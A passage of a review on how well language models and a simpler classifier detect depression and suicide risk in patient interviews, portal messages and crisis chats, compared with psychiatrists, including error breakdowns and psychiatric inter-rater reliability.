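These interviews were spoken, so the scores don't measure how well a model would do on messages in a clinic's inbox. The study is still relevant because Kim, Son and colleagues compared models directly with psychiatrists, in people whose tiredness and poor sleep could come from cancer or from depression. They also classified the reasons for the disagreements in more detail than any of the message studies did.

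### Thirty-nine ratings per patient

Between April 2024 and May 2025, three psychiatrists who specialise in cancer care interviewed 101 adults at three hospitals. The team recruited patients consecutively, whereas the diabetes team had picked out clear cases. Eighteen patients were having a major depressive episode, most of them a moderate one.

Each interview covered 29 psychiatric symptoms, four physical symptoms, and six questions about how much these symptoms interfered with the patient's life. The psychiatrist rated each of the 39 items from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the problem was clinically significant. An app recorded the time of each rating, linking it to the part of the conversation that prompted it. The team lost eight ratings to damaged recordings, leaving 3,931. More than half of these were 0, and 743 (19%) were 2 or 3.

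Software transcribed the interviews, and assistants corrected the transcripts by hand. From June to August 2025, the team gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), all of which are old by the end of 2026. Each model received the whole Korean transcript, with the relevant passage marked for every item, and returned 39 scores with a short reason for each. The team included no worked examples in the prompt. They instructed the model to act as a psychiatrist specialising in cancer, to judge each symptom over the past week or two, and to score low if its frequency, duration or effect was unclear.

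### How close the models came

The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. It falls if one rater consistently scores higher than the other. The table also gives the results at the cutoff of 2. The last two rows are calculated from the published error counts.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
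|---|---|---|---|
| ICC with the psychiatrists | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| Exactly the same score | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.857 | 0.879 | 0.825 |
| Specificity | 0.955 | 0.934 | 0.929 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.732 |
| Significant items missed (of 743) | 106 | 90 | 130 |
| Other items rated significant (of 3,188) | 142 | 211 | 225 |

To measure agreement between psychiatrists, the team had another psychiatrist rate 30 of the interviews without seeing the first ratings. The ICC was 0.904 for 15 highly distressed patients and 0.899 for 15 chosen regardless of severity. The seven clinicians who labelled the American cancer patients' messages agreed far less, with an alpha of 0.38, although alpha and the ICC are different measures. The Korean psychiatrists had whole interviews to work from and rated specific symptoms on a defined scale.

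GPT-4o agreed with psychiatrists almost as closely as two psychiatrists agreed with each other. With only 15 patients in each group, the gap could be due to chance. GPT-4o's ratings fell on the wrong side of the cutoff 248 times in 3,931. We can't tell whether a second psychiatrist would have done so as often, because the paper reports the psychiatrists' agreement only as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

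The ICC pools all 39 items, which probably raises the models' ICCs. Some symptoms are common in cancer patients and others are rare, so a program that gave every patient the typical score for each item would agree with the psychiatrists to some extent. An ICC calculated separately for each item would show how well a model distinguishes between patients.

Most of the mismatches must have been by a single point, because the published ICCs and shares of identical scores would otherwise be inconsistent. In about 60% of GPT-4o's mismatches, its score was on the same side of the cutoff as the psychiatrist's, for example when it gave a 0 and the psychiatrist gave a 1.

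Even a low error rate per item adds up over 39 items. The psychiatrists found an average of 7.4 significant items per patient, while GPT-4o found 7.7, Gemini 8.3 and Claude 8.6. The excess was statistically significant for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-4o. Similar totals can hide errors because a missed symptom and a falsely rated one cancel out. GPT-4o wrongly rated 1.4 items per patient as significant and missed one. A clinic that followed up every patient with at least one significant item would therefore call many people, even with a model whose specificity is above 95%.

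### What lay behind the disagreements

The three models had 904 mismatches at the cutoff. The psychiatrist who reviewed them set aside the ambiguous ones and assigned each of the rest one of eight causes. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the number of ratings that were too high and the second is the number that were too low.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
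| Too ambiguous to judge | 97 | 88 | 118 |
| Severity criteria misapplied | 35 / 41 | 76 / 13 | 81 / 13 |
| Indirect emotional cues misread | 9 / 23 | 25 / 44 | 17 / 71 |
| Evidence taken from another symptom | 11 / 5 | 13 / 2 | 6 / 1 |
| Physical and psychiatric symptoms confused | 7 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Wrong time period | 3 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
| Patient's words misunderstood | 3 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 3 |
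| Personality taken for a symptom | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Assigned to the wrong kind of symptom | 1 / 7 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 8 |

Ambiguous speech accounted for 39% of GPT-4o's mismatches, 29% of Claude's and 33% of Gemini's. The models often had trouble with the same passages, since the 303 mismatches attributed to ambiguous speech involved only 170 different ratings. A passage that is ambiguous in writing may have been clear to the interviewer, who could hear the patient's voice and see their face.

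When Kim and colleagues left out these 170 ratings, the F1 scores of all three models rose. The higher scores somewhat favor the models, because the researchers removed ambiguous passages only if at least one model disagreed with the psychiatrist. Ambiguous passages on which all three models agreed with the psychiatrist still count as successes.

### Thresholds

Misapplied severity criteria were the most common cause of clear errors, accounting for 259 of the 601. In an invented example, a woman says that she cries now and then when she thinks about her children but gets on with her day. The psychiatrist rates her low mood 1 and the model rates it 2. Both ratings record the symptom, but they differ on whether it is severe enough to matter clinically.

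Claude and Gemini made this mistake mostly by rating items too high, although the prompt told them to score low when in doubt. Even without the ambiguous cases, Claude rated 145 items too high and 68 too low, and Gemini rated 141 too high and 96 too low. GPT-4o was nearly even, with 73 too high and 78 too low. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* found a similar tendency in 11 models tested on interviews with 373 people, where most errors came from treating ordinary experiences as signs of illness. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the strongest, had a sensitivity of 0.93 but a specificity of only 0.58.

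A clinic can partly correct a model that consistently rates too high by raising the cutoff. In Lin's experiment with the PHQ-8, each extra point a model added to people's total scores led to about 13 more flags per 100 people near the middle of the range. But the cutoff does less to determine which people a model flags. When Lin made reasonably accurate models flag the same number of people, pairs of models still disagreed on 18% of the participants on average.

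Better instructions might also help. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) used a language-model system to rate interviews on the Hamilton depression and anxiety scales. They added conventions from expert clinicians' notes, such as not counting insomnia that has an obvious outside cause and separating realistic self-reproach from pathological guilt. They report that these made the ratings more stable, with an ICC of 0.877. All five authors work for the company that developed the system. Longer instructions don't always help. The Korean team first tried describing each score separately for every symptom, but a pilot suggested that models applied one general scale more consistently.

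### Missed hints

Indirect emotional cues caused 189 clear errors, and in 138 of them the model rated the symptom too low. Such cues caused about three quarters of Gemini's clear underestimates, two thirds of Claude's and under a third of GPT-4o's. The prompt had told the models to allow for indirect expressions of emotion.

In a hypothetical interview, a patient tells the psychiatrist that she has given her winter coats to her sister because she won't be needing them. She hasn't mentioned sadness, but a psychiatrist would want to know what she meant. A model that looks for a stated symptom, its frequency and its effects could easily score her remark 0.

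Clinics can't solve this by changing the cutoff. Raising it to remove Claude's and Gemini's false alarms would mean missing even more patients who only hint at their distress, and lowering it would flag more people like the woman who cries now and then. Portal messages probably contain many such hints of distress.

### Physical symptoms read as psychological

Confusing physical and psychiatric symptoms caused only 30 of the 601 clear errors. In all 30, a model rated the psychiatric symptom too high. The psychiatrist found no case in which a model had dismissed real depression as a side effect of cancer or its treatment.

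The low number is encouraging, but the study's design may explain part of it. The scale had separate items for physical symptoms, so a model could record a patient's exhaustion without counting it as depression. Only some of the 39 items, such as sleep and appetite, make it easy to mistake physical symptoms for psychiatric ones. The reviewer also had to choose a single cause for each error, and could reasonably have attributed an overrating of chemotherapy-induced insomnia to the severity criteria instead.

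The same Gemini model made this kind of mistake much more often on short notes. Masukawa, Meguro and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting spiritual pain in electronic medical records using large language models*, gave it 500 nursing notes about 109 patients in Japan who were dying of cancer and asked whether each note showed spiritual pain, which they define as distress at losing one's existence and the meaning of one's life. Gemini found all 56 positive notes but also flagged 111 others. In 59 of those, it mistook physical decline or physical symptoms for spiritual pain. One of these notes described a patient who wanted to go to the toilet but couldn't sit up because of swollen legs. Another 28 false alarms came from delirium.

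The two results aren't directly comparable. Spiritual pain includes distress at losing one's independence, so a note about a patient who can't sit up is easy to misread, and the team had picked notes that contained related words. But the nursing notes, like portal messages, are short and don't show how the patient feels about the physical problem, so the Korean result may be too optimistic for messages.

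Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, also report that GPT-4o overrated insomnia and bodily symptoms in a test with ten simulated patients. They counted only five such errors in three rounds of scoring, and in each the model gave a 3 on an item whose scale stops at 2. These look more like failures to follow the scoring sheet than confusion between physical and mental illness. The test does show that total scores can hide mistakes, because GPT-4o's totals had an ICC of 0.974 with the scripted scores even though it gave all ten patients a 0 for weight loss, whatever the script specified.

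### Well-organised reasons for wrong ratings

The psychiatrists in the Stanford diabetes study found the models' explanations logical even when the labels were wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this more systematically in the Korean interviews. In June and July 2026 they had three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, grade every explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities, without knowing which model had written it:

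- Citation is how specifically the explanation refers to what the patient said.
- Structure is whether it sets out the evidence, an interpretation and a score.
- Mapping is whether the score fits the interpretation.
- Expansion is how far it goes beyond the transcript.

Claude's explanations had the highest grades for citation (4.7) and structure (4.5). GPT-4o's had the lowest (4.3 and 4.0), but its ratings were the closest to the psychiatrists'. Within each model, errors were larger when explanations were better structured or went further beyond the transcript. Errors were also larger with more citation for GPT-4o and Claude, but not for Gemini. Only better mapping was associated with smaller errors in all three models.

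As in the diabetes study, a model can give a well-structured explanation while using the wrong threshold. For example, it might quote the woman who cries now and then, interpret this as low mood with an emotional impact, and conclude with a rating of 2, and its explanation would still get a high grade for structure.

Structure probably doesn't cause errors. The model has little to explain and is unlikely to make a mistake when a patient simply denies a symptom, but when a patient talks at length about a symptom of middling severity, it has more to quote and interpret, and the right score is harder to determine. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that expansion may just be a sign of a difficult case.

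The grades are also uncertain. Psychiatrists graded the explanations for ten patients too, and their agreement with the models' average grades ranged from an ICC of 0.65 to 0.82, with only moderate agreement on citation and structure. When the team used the psychiatrists' grades, the relationships with error were in the same direction, but not all were statistically significant.

Mapping is the most useful of the four for a clinic because a nurse can check it without knowing the right answer. If an explanation describes a patient's low mood as occasional and mild but the rating is clinically significant, she has good reason to doubt the rating. This check would not catch the explanation of the crying woman, because the interpretation fits the score.

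### What a message leaves out

A patient in chemotherapy might write to her clinic, "I'm hardly sleeping, is that the steroids?" A psychiatrist interviewing her would ask how many nights a week this happens, when it began, what keeps her awake and how she manages the next day. Sleeping badly for two nights after each steroid dose would score low, while lying awake for three weeks worrying about dying and no longer leaving the house would score high. The Korean scale depends on these details, which her message doesn't give. Under the Korean prompt, a model would have to give her a low score.

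A patient writing a message also can't deny symptoms that nobody has asked about. A psychiatrist who rates hopelessness 0 has usually asked about it or at least had the chance. A patient who isn't hopeless and one who is but doesn't mention it may write the same message.

How much an interview reveals about symptoms depends heavily on the questions asked. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to judge whether interviews contained enough evidence to score each of eight symptoms. The panel found enough for 74% of the symptoms in Chinese psychiatric interviews that clinicians had scored on the Hamilton scale, but for only 2% in American interviews about general distress. The two sets also differ in language and in how the researchers prepared the transcripts, so the questions can't explain the whole gap. Three models often matched the recorded score anyway,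 but 69% to 97% of their correct answers lacked enough support in the text. A model can do this by, for instance, guessing that a symptom nobody mentioned is absent.

Zhu and colleagues, whose interviewers did not ask about symptoms, got far worse results than the Korean team. Their Matthews correlation coefficients, on which 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers, ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 calculated from the Korean error counts. Their models had the harder task of making a diagnosis, but the lack of questions about symptoms probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

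A model could also be allowed to answer that it can't tell. Lenz and colleagues used simulated interviews with this option, and GPT-5.1, a newer model than those in the Korean study, chose it readily. Its most common error was to call a symptom impossible to assess when the experts considered it absent. Clinicians mostly gave a definite answer when the experts thought the interview didn't provide one. For portal messages, "can't tell" could be a useful answer if it prompted someone to ask the patient a question.

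The models in the Korean study also had the advantage of the psychiatrists' time stamps, which marked where in the conversation to look for each symptom. The important sentence in a portal message is unmarked, though it is easier to find than in an interview because messages are short. But a model must first determine whether a sentence about steroids or a cancelled class has anything to do with the patient's mood.

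### The limits the team acknowledges

Kim and colleagues call their study exploratory. Of the 101 patients, 88 were women and 70 had breast cancer, and all spoke Korean. Because the 3,931 ratings come from these same patients, they carry much less information than ratings of 3,931 separate patients would. The models had only the text, while the psychiatrists could also see and hear the patients. The results apply to particular versions of the models, and later versions may make different mistakes.

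One psychiatrist classified all the mismatches. A second reviewed 150 of them and agreed well on which were ambiguous (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). That check did not cover the eight causes assigned to clear errors, so that breakdown depends largely on one person's judgement.

The team also didn't test whether a model's 39 ratings lead to the right conclusion about a patient, such as whether she is having a major depressive episode. Only 18 patients were having one, so any estimate would have been rough.

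Outsiders can't easily check the work, because the interviews are confidential and the team will consider access only for audits. Kim and colleagues disclose that three of the nine authors have ties to Genesis Lab, a company in Seoul. One co-founded it, another works there and helped analyse the data, and the third, the senior psychiatrist, is a non-executive director. The company did not fund the study and made none of the three models tested.

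## Crisis messages: a detector in daily use and later tests of language models

The Korean psychiatrists could ask a patient at once about a worrying remark, but a clinic that gets such a remark in writing has to notice it first. Messages that signal suicidal thoughts are the most important to catch. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1), a program in daily use that looks for these messages in the chat system of Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online. CMD-1 is older and much simpler than a large language model.

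### How CMD-1 works

Cerebral's patients write to their care teams about appointments, medication and other matters. CMD-1 is designed to flag the few messages that a crisis specialist should read because they suggest self-injury, domestic violence, or thoughts of suicide or of harming someone else. Ambiguous messages, such as "I need help" or "I'm so depressed", also count as crises.

The program first discards every message that contains none of 275 listed words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible". It then uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each remaining message is a crisis message, based on its individual words and phrases of up to five words.

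Crises were so rare that the team had trouble finding examples to train on. The labellers found 17 among 596 random messages that had passed the filter. The team then labelled messages that patients in the company's log of past crises had written in the seven days before each crisis, and found 365 crises in 606 messages. They trained the detector on 721 messages from the combined set and first tested it on the other 481. Crises made up about a third of each group. Crisis specialists had trained the three labellers and settled their disagreements.

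To set the cutoff, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many harmless messages they would read to avoid missing one crisis, and after discussion they settled on 20. On that basis the program should flag a message whenever 20 times the probability of a crisis exceeds the probability of no crisis, which happens when the probability of a crisis is above 1/21, or about 0.048. This holds only if the program's probabilities are accurate, and a program trained on a set full of crises tends to overestimate the probability of a crisis. The team therefore searched for the cutoff that gave the lowest total of false alarms and missed crises, counting each missed crisis as 20 false alarms. The paper gives this cutoff as 0.01. Akshay Swaminathan argues in Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) that the cutoff should be chosen by the people who use the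 flags, who at Cerebral were the clinical teams.

In the first test, CMD-1 found 99% of the crises but also flagged 88% of the other messages.

### One month of real messages

The team then ran CMD-1 on every message that patients sent in October 2022. The last row follows from the published recall and precision.

| | Messages | Crises among them |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by patients | 102,471 | 533 to 557 |
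| Passed the keyword filter | 9,795 | 529 |
| Flagged | ~780 | ~516 |

CMD-1 had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.66. Specialists had about 25 flagged messages a day to read, of which eight or nine were false alarms. The published specificity of 0.97 fits only the messages that had passed the filter. CMD-1 wrongly flagged about one in 380 of all harmless messages.

Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the improvement over the first test to the choice of messages. Many of the harmless messages in that test came from patients who were about to have a crisis, and those are harder to tell from a crisis message than a thank-you note is. This is plausible, but the result of their check is odd. When they randomly removed harmless October messages until crises were as common as in the first test, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.82, although random removal should leave it almost unchanged. The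 cutoff of 0.01 is also puzzling, because the typical harmless message in October scored 0.019. A cutoff that low would have flagged more than half of the harmless messages that reached the scoring step, so the cutoff in daily use was presumably higher.

The precision figure is fairly solid, because a crisis specialist judged every flag. The recall figure is weaker, because nobody reread the roughly 101,700 messages that CMD-1 left unflagged. The team counted an unflagged message as a crisis only if support staff had reported it, as company policy requires. These reports added 17 missed crises. The keyword filter had blocked four of them because they used phrases missing from its list, such as "not feeling okay". A table in the same paper gives 28 blocked crises instead of four, which would lower recall to about 0.93. Staff may also have overlooked some crises. If one in every thousand unflagged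 messages was an unreported crisis, recall would be about 0.81.

### From nine hours to ten minutes

Every ten minutes, a script collects the new messages, runs CMD-1 on them and posts the flagged ones to the crisis team's Slack channel, each with its text and a link to the patient's chart. A specialist reads each post and marks whether the flag was appropriate. The team stores these answers and can use them to retrain CMD-1.

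The median time from a patient sending a message to a specialist triaging it was between 8 and 13 minutes on each day of the month, including weekends. The specialists usually took a minute or less, so most of the delay came before the post appeared. Running the script more often would probably shorten the delay.

Before CMD-1, response times averaged over nine hours, according to an internal analysis. That average covers chat messages in general, and a few that waited all weekend could have raised it a good deal. The new figure is the median wait for flagged messages until a specialist presses a button, which may be some time before anyone speaks to the patient. The gain is probably large, since patients in crisis no longer wait behind people rescheduling appointments, but these figures can't measure it. The study didn't examine whether fewer patients needed emergency care.

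Staff still read unflagged messages in the usual way, so a crisis message that CMD-1 misses waits as long as it would have without the program.

### Outside mental health care

Cerebral's patients were all in mental health treatment, yet only about one message in 190 was a crisis. In a diabetes clinic the share is surely lower. If it were a tenth as high and CMD-1 made errors at the same rates, only about one flag in six would be right. The error rates would probably get worse too, because the filter's list includes "feel terrible", which people with heart failure or in chemotherapy write about physical symptoms.

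Messages from general medical patients contain some information about suicide risk. At the Mayo Clinic, Bhandarkar and colleagues found that messages sent in the 30 days before a suicide-related event were more negative in tone, on average, than randomly chosen messages.

### GPT-4 and six clinicians, 2024

*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) checked both clinicians and a language model against patients' own answers, whereas CMD-1's labels came from people who had read the messages. New patients of Brightside, an online mental health provider, described their feelings in their own words and separately answered a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Three psychiatrists, three psychologists and a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 read only the descriptions and predicted which patients reported suicidal thoughts with a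 plan.

GPT-4 had a recall of 0.62 and a precision of 0.60 on 140 patients who reported suicidal thoughts at intake and 200 who never did. The clinicians averaged 0.53 and 0.70, with individual recalls from 0.32 to 0.66. When GPT-4 and the clinicians also learned whether each patient had attempted suicide before, GPT-4's recall rose to 0.84, but its precision fell to 0.54 because it flagged nearly half of the patients who had never reported suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' average recall rose to 0.59 and their average precision to 0.77.

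For 22 of the 140 patients, all six clinicians wrongly predicted no. By GPT-4's count, only 38 of the 140 had explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm. Someone in serious danger can write a message that gives an expert no reason to worry, and a program that reads only that message can't be expected to do much better.

### Transcripts from krisenchat

Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, used 100 real transcripts from krisenchat, a German chat service for people up to 25 in crisis. All came from girls and young women aged 14 or over. Four psychologists from the service's suicide prevention unit independently rated each transcript on a 16-item scale of risk factors. The majority rating on each item determined whether the person's risk was low, moderate, high or very high. The team chose the sample to include 25 people at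 each level.

The team ran a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023. For each item, software selected the five transcript passages that seemed most relevant, and the model judged those. The table shows how closely the psychologists agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) and what share of the people at each level the model also placed at that level when run at its most predictable setting.

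| Risk level | Agreement among psychologists | Model's recall, no examples | Model's recall, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| High | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Very high | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Without examples, the model underrated risk: it placed about half of the people at moderate risk or above in the low group and found almost nobody in the top two groups. With examples, it overrated half of the low-risk people and underrated two thirds of those at very high risk.

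These recall figures count a very-high-risk person rated "high" as a miss, although a clinic would call that person either way. If the clinic followed up everyone rated above low, the prompt with examples would catch about 92% of the people who needed follow-up and wrongly flag half of the low-risk group. Without examples, it would catch 49% and wrongly flag 7%. In the Stanford diabetes study, examples had the opposite effect and made models flag less often, so a clinic has to test a prompt on its own messages to learn whether it tends to miss people or flag too many.

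The paper's measure of agreement between the model and psychologists can be misleading. Without examples, agreement for very high risk was 0.75, which seems good, but the model had found only 6% of those people. The model's reasoning also contained errors that a reader would notice. In one case, it included the patient's confirmation that she had a suicide plan, but its conclusion was that she had expressed no current suicidal thoughts.

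The set-up may be partly to blame. People at very high risk had typically sent 370 messages, against 74 for those at low risk, so five passages covered much less of what the very-high-risk group had written. A portal message, by contrast, is short enough for a model to read in full.

Other models also have trouble with the middle of the scale. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested fine-tuned language models on transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline. The best ones were better at separating high-risk calls from the rest than at separating calls with any sign of risk from those with none.

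### Synthetic journals at NeuroFlow

Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, got much better results on easier material. NeuroFlow, a digital mental health company, offers patients journaling exercises. To protect patients' privacy, the team had GPT-4o Mini write 500 journal entries and kept 125 that clinicians thought a person could have written. Five clinicians and five OpenAI models released in 2023 and 2024 rated the suicide risk in each entry as none, low, moderate or high. The team also combined the five models' ratings into a single rating for each entry.

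Exact agreement among the five clinicians was 56%. The combined models matched the clinicians' consensus on 65.6% of the entries. The team counted a rating of moderate or high as a need to intervene, and on the simpler question of whether to intervene, the models matched the consensus on 92% of the entries. They missed 3 of the 50 entries that called for intervention and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 75.

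The models overrated risk mostly at the bottom of the scale. The clinicians rated 55 entries as no risk and the models rated only 31 that way, while the models used "low" twice as often as the clinicians. Those errors don't affect what the clinic does as long as it acts only on ratings of "moderate" or higher.

On the 42 entries the clinicians were least confident about, their agreement was barely better than chance, and the models matched their decision to intervene 83% of the time. GPT-4o Mini also wrote the entries it later rated, which may have made them easier for it to interpret. Four in ten entries called for intervention. If crises were as rare as they were at Cerebral, only about one flag in twenty would be correct at the same error rates.

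### Newer models and untidy messages

Models from 2026 still do far better on cases written by physicians than on real patient messages. For *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians labelled 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They found 165 hazards, ranging from heart symptoms to behavioural health, so the scores don't show how the models handled suicidal messages in particular. GPT-5.5 found 32% of the hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 found 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2%, although their instructions were to escalate when in doubt. On 41 cases written by physicians, the same models found 85%, 81% and 30%, respectively. The real messages used simpler, more colloquial language.

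Giving the models similar labelled messages as examples raised recall on the written cases, to 100% for GPT-5.5 and Claude, but lowered both models' recall on the real messages.

Medical detail can also cause a model to miss suicidal thoughts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes invented patients with suicidal thoughts, for whom the chatbot should have shown a banner with a crisis line. It did so in only 4 of 14 cases, and less reliably in the more severe ones. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained no examination findings and in none of 16 when it included normal findings. The same problem could affect portal messages from people with diabetes or heart disease, which often contain readings and test results.

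### What an urgent flag needs

Messages that suggest suicidal thoughts need their own route to someone who can act within minutes, while those that suggest only depression can wait until a nurse has time to call. A model told to look for "depression or anxiety" answers yes to both. The clinic could ask the model a second question about urgency, with a lower threshold for flagging, and send any yes straight to a trained person. That person needs the whole message and the patient's chart, as Cerebral's specialists have.

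*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) followed 650 adults who used Sona, a mental health chatbot, for 30 days. Alerts came from a PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm and from Claude Opus 4.7, which read each conversation after it ended. Staff first tried to contact the person an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, but they reached only 73 of 172 people (42%). In an earlier phase without text messages, they reached 31%.

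One person turned out to have current suicidal thoughts and a plan. After the first alert, staff could not reach the person by phone, email or text. A second alert came a month later, and this time they got through by text, and the county crisis service arranged a visit. A clinic therefore needs several ways to reach a patient, an up-to-date emergency contact and a rule for when to ask local services to check on someone.

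Nights and weekends are the hardest times for an ordinary clinic to cover. Sona's clinicians were on duty around the clock from Monday to Friday, and the app gave the questionnaire only in those hours. People could talk to the chatbot at any time, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. A clinic's portal also accepts messages at all times, but a clinic open 40 hours a week is staffed for less than a quarter of them. Several clinics could share one crisis team. A clinic without cover at nights and weekends shouldn't let patients believe that someone is monitoring their messages then.

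Sona also showed people a crisis line number, such as 988 in the US, as soon as the questionnaire raised an alert. This helps only if the program detects the danger, so a portal should show the number to everyone who writes a message, along with the hours when staff read them. Patients should also be told beforehand that a message may lead to a call. In interviews, Sona's users appreciated the calls but were surprised by them, even when they remembered being told about them.

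In a separate test, the classifier behind Sona's alerts flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 others. That test left out ambiguous conversations, much as the main Stanford diabetes test left out messages on which its readers disagreed. A clinic needs its own check on what its program misses. Rereading unflagged messages at random would be slow, since at Cerebral only about one in 6,000 was a known crisis. Reading the ones that scored just below the cutoff would be quicker, but this requires a program that produces scores, as CMD-1 does, rather than only a yes or no.

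## What the studies share, where they differ, and how far psychiatrists agree

The table compares the six tests, showing the model with the best F1 in each. The last column gives the calculated precision each model would have had if 10% of the texts had been positive, as in the cancer messages, and its recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same.

| Text and patients | Who set the label | Share positive | Model | Precision | Recall | Precision at 10% positive |
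|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 606 clear-cut portal messages, diabetes | A researcher, confirmed by one psychiatrist | 50% | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | ~0.91 | 0.95 | ~0.54 |
| 39 difficult portal messages, diabetes | Two psychiatrists together | 36% | DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 907 portal messages, cancer | Seven health professionals, mostly one per message | 10% | BERT (2018) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
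| Years of portal messages, heart disease | The diagnosis in the chart | Unclear | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.51 | 0.84 | Unknown |
| 3,931 symptom ratings from 101 interviews, cancer | The psychiatrist who held the interview | 19% | GPT-4o (2024) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 102,471 chat messages, online mental health care | Crisis specialists | 0.5% | CMD-1 (2022) | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

### Where the high scores come from

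On the clear-cut diabetes messages, 91% of Llama 3.1 405B's flags were right. If one message in ten were positive and the error rates stayed the same, only about 54% of its flags would be right. The share of positive messages therefore explains much of the gap between the diabetes and cancer rows.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how hard the negative messages were to tell from positive ones. The clearest example is CMD-1, which Swaminathan and colleagues tested first on messages from patients who were often close to a crisis and then on a month of ordinary messages. If 10% of messages were positive, its precision would be 0.11 in the first test and 0.98 in the second. The team retrained CMD-1 between the tests and may have used a different cutoff, so the negatives may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is much larger than any between models in the table.

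Three of the six tests included Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 was 0.91 on the clear-cut diabetes messages and at most 0.70 on the difficult ones, and it works out to about 0.64 on the heart patients' messages.

In the Korean interviews, a moderate share of cases were positive and precision was good. The psychiatrists had asked about each symptom and rated it on a defined scale, so the text usually contained the answer. The cancer messages had neither advantage, and their readers often disagreed.

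The six tests differ in too many ways to show how much each design choice matters, but the spread in their results is typical of the field. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, reports F1 scores from 0.42 to 0.93 and accuracies from 50% to 97% across 31 studies on depression. The studies with the highest scores used BERT and related models, which are much older and smaller than today's chatbots, on texts such as tweets and interviews.

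CMD-1's daily precision also varied within a single test, from 0.48 to 0.85 over the month. With about 25 flags a day, chance alone would produce swings of roughly that size, so a clinic monitoring its own system should judge it over weeks.

### What "as good as a psychiatrist" can mean

A model might be as good as a psychiatrist in that it agrees with one psychiatrist about as often as a second psychiatrist would. It might instead match psychiatrists' accuracy when both are judged against a better standard than one person's opinion, such as an expert panel or a structured interview. Or patients might do as well when a model screens their messages as when a psychiatrist reads them, though none of the six tests measured how patients fared.

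The standard a model has to meet therefore depends on how far psychiatrists agree, and raw percentages are a poor measure of their agreement. At Cerebral, the labellers all agreed on 92.8% of 300 random messages, which could be barely better than chance or far better, depending on where the messages came from. If they were ordinary messages that had passed the keyword filter, about 2.8% were crises, and three people marking that share at random would all agree on 91.8%. If they came from the set that the team had enriched with crises, three people marking at random would all agree on only about 35%.

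Kappa corrects for chance in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. For the Cerebral labellers, it would be about 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

### The DSM-5 field trials

The best-known figures on agreement between psychiatric clinicians come from trials the American Psychiatric Association ran before it published the DSM-5 in 2013. The trials enrolled 2,246 adults and children at academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians who didn't know the patient interviewed them separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, and neither saw the other's conclusions. The clinicians applied the new criteria but interviewed patients as they normally would, without a structured interview such as the SCID.

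Darrel Regier and colleagues reported the results for individual diagnoses in 2013. Kappa was 0.28 for major depression (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder (0.02 to 0.36). It was much higher for post-traumatic stress disorder, at 0.67.

If two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 means they agree on about 70% of patients, against 58% by chance. When one diagnoses major depression, the other does so only about half the time. A model that flagged half of the patients one clinician diagnosed would therefore do about as well as the other clinician on those patients, although its reported recall would be 0.5.

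### Objections to reading 0.28 as unreliability

The two clinicians in the field trials didn't have the same information. A patient may feel better a week later, or mention something to one interviewer and not to the other. Older studies of agreement usually played a recording of one interview to a second rater, who heard the same answers. If the interviewer had skipped a set of questions because a disorder seemed unlikely, the second rater had little basis for diagnosing it.

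Michael Chmielewski and colleagues compared the two methods in 2015, using criteria from the previous edition, DSM-IV. Kappa averaged 0.80 across diagnoses with recordings and 0.47 with separate interviews. Much of the apparent drop in reliability with DSM-5 may therefore reflect a stricter test.

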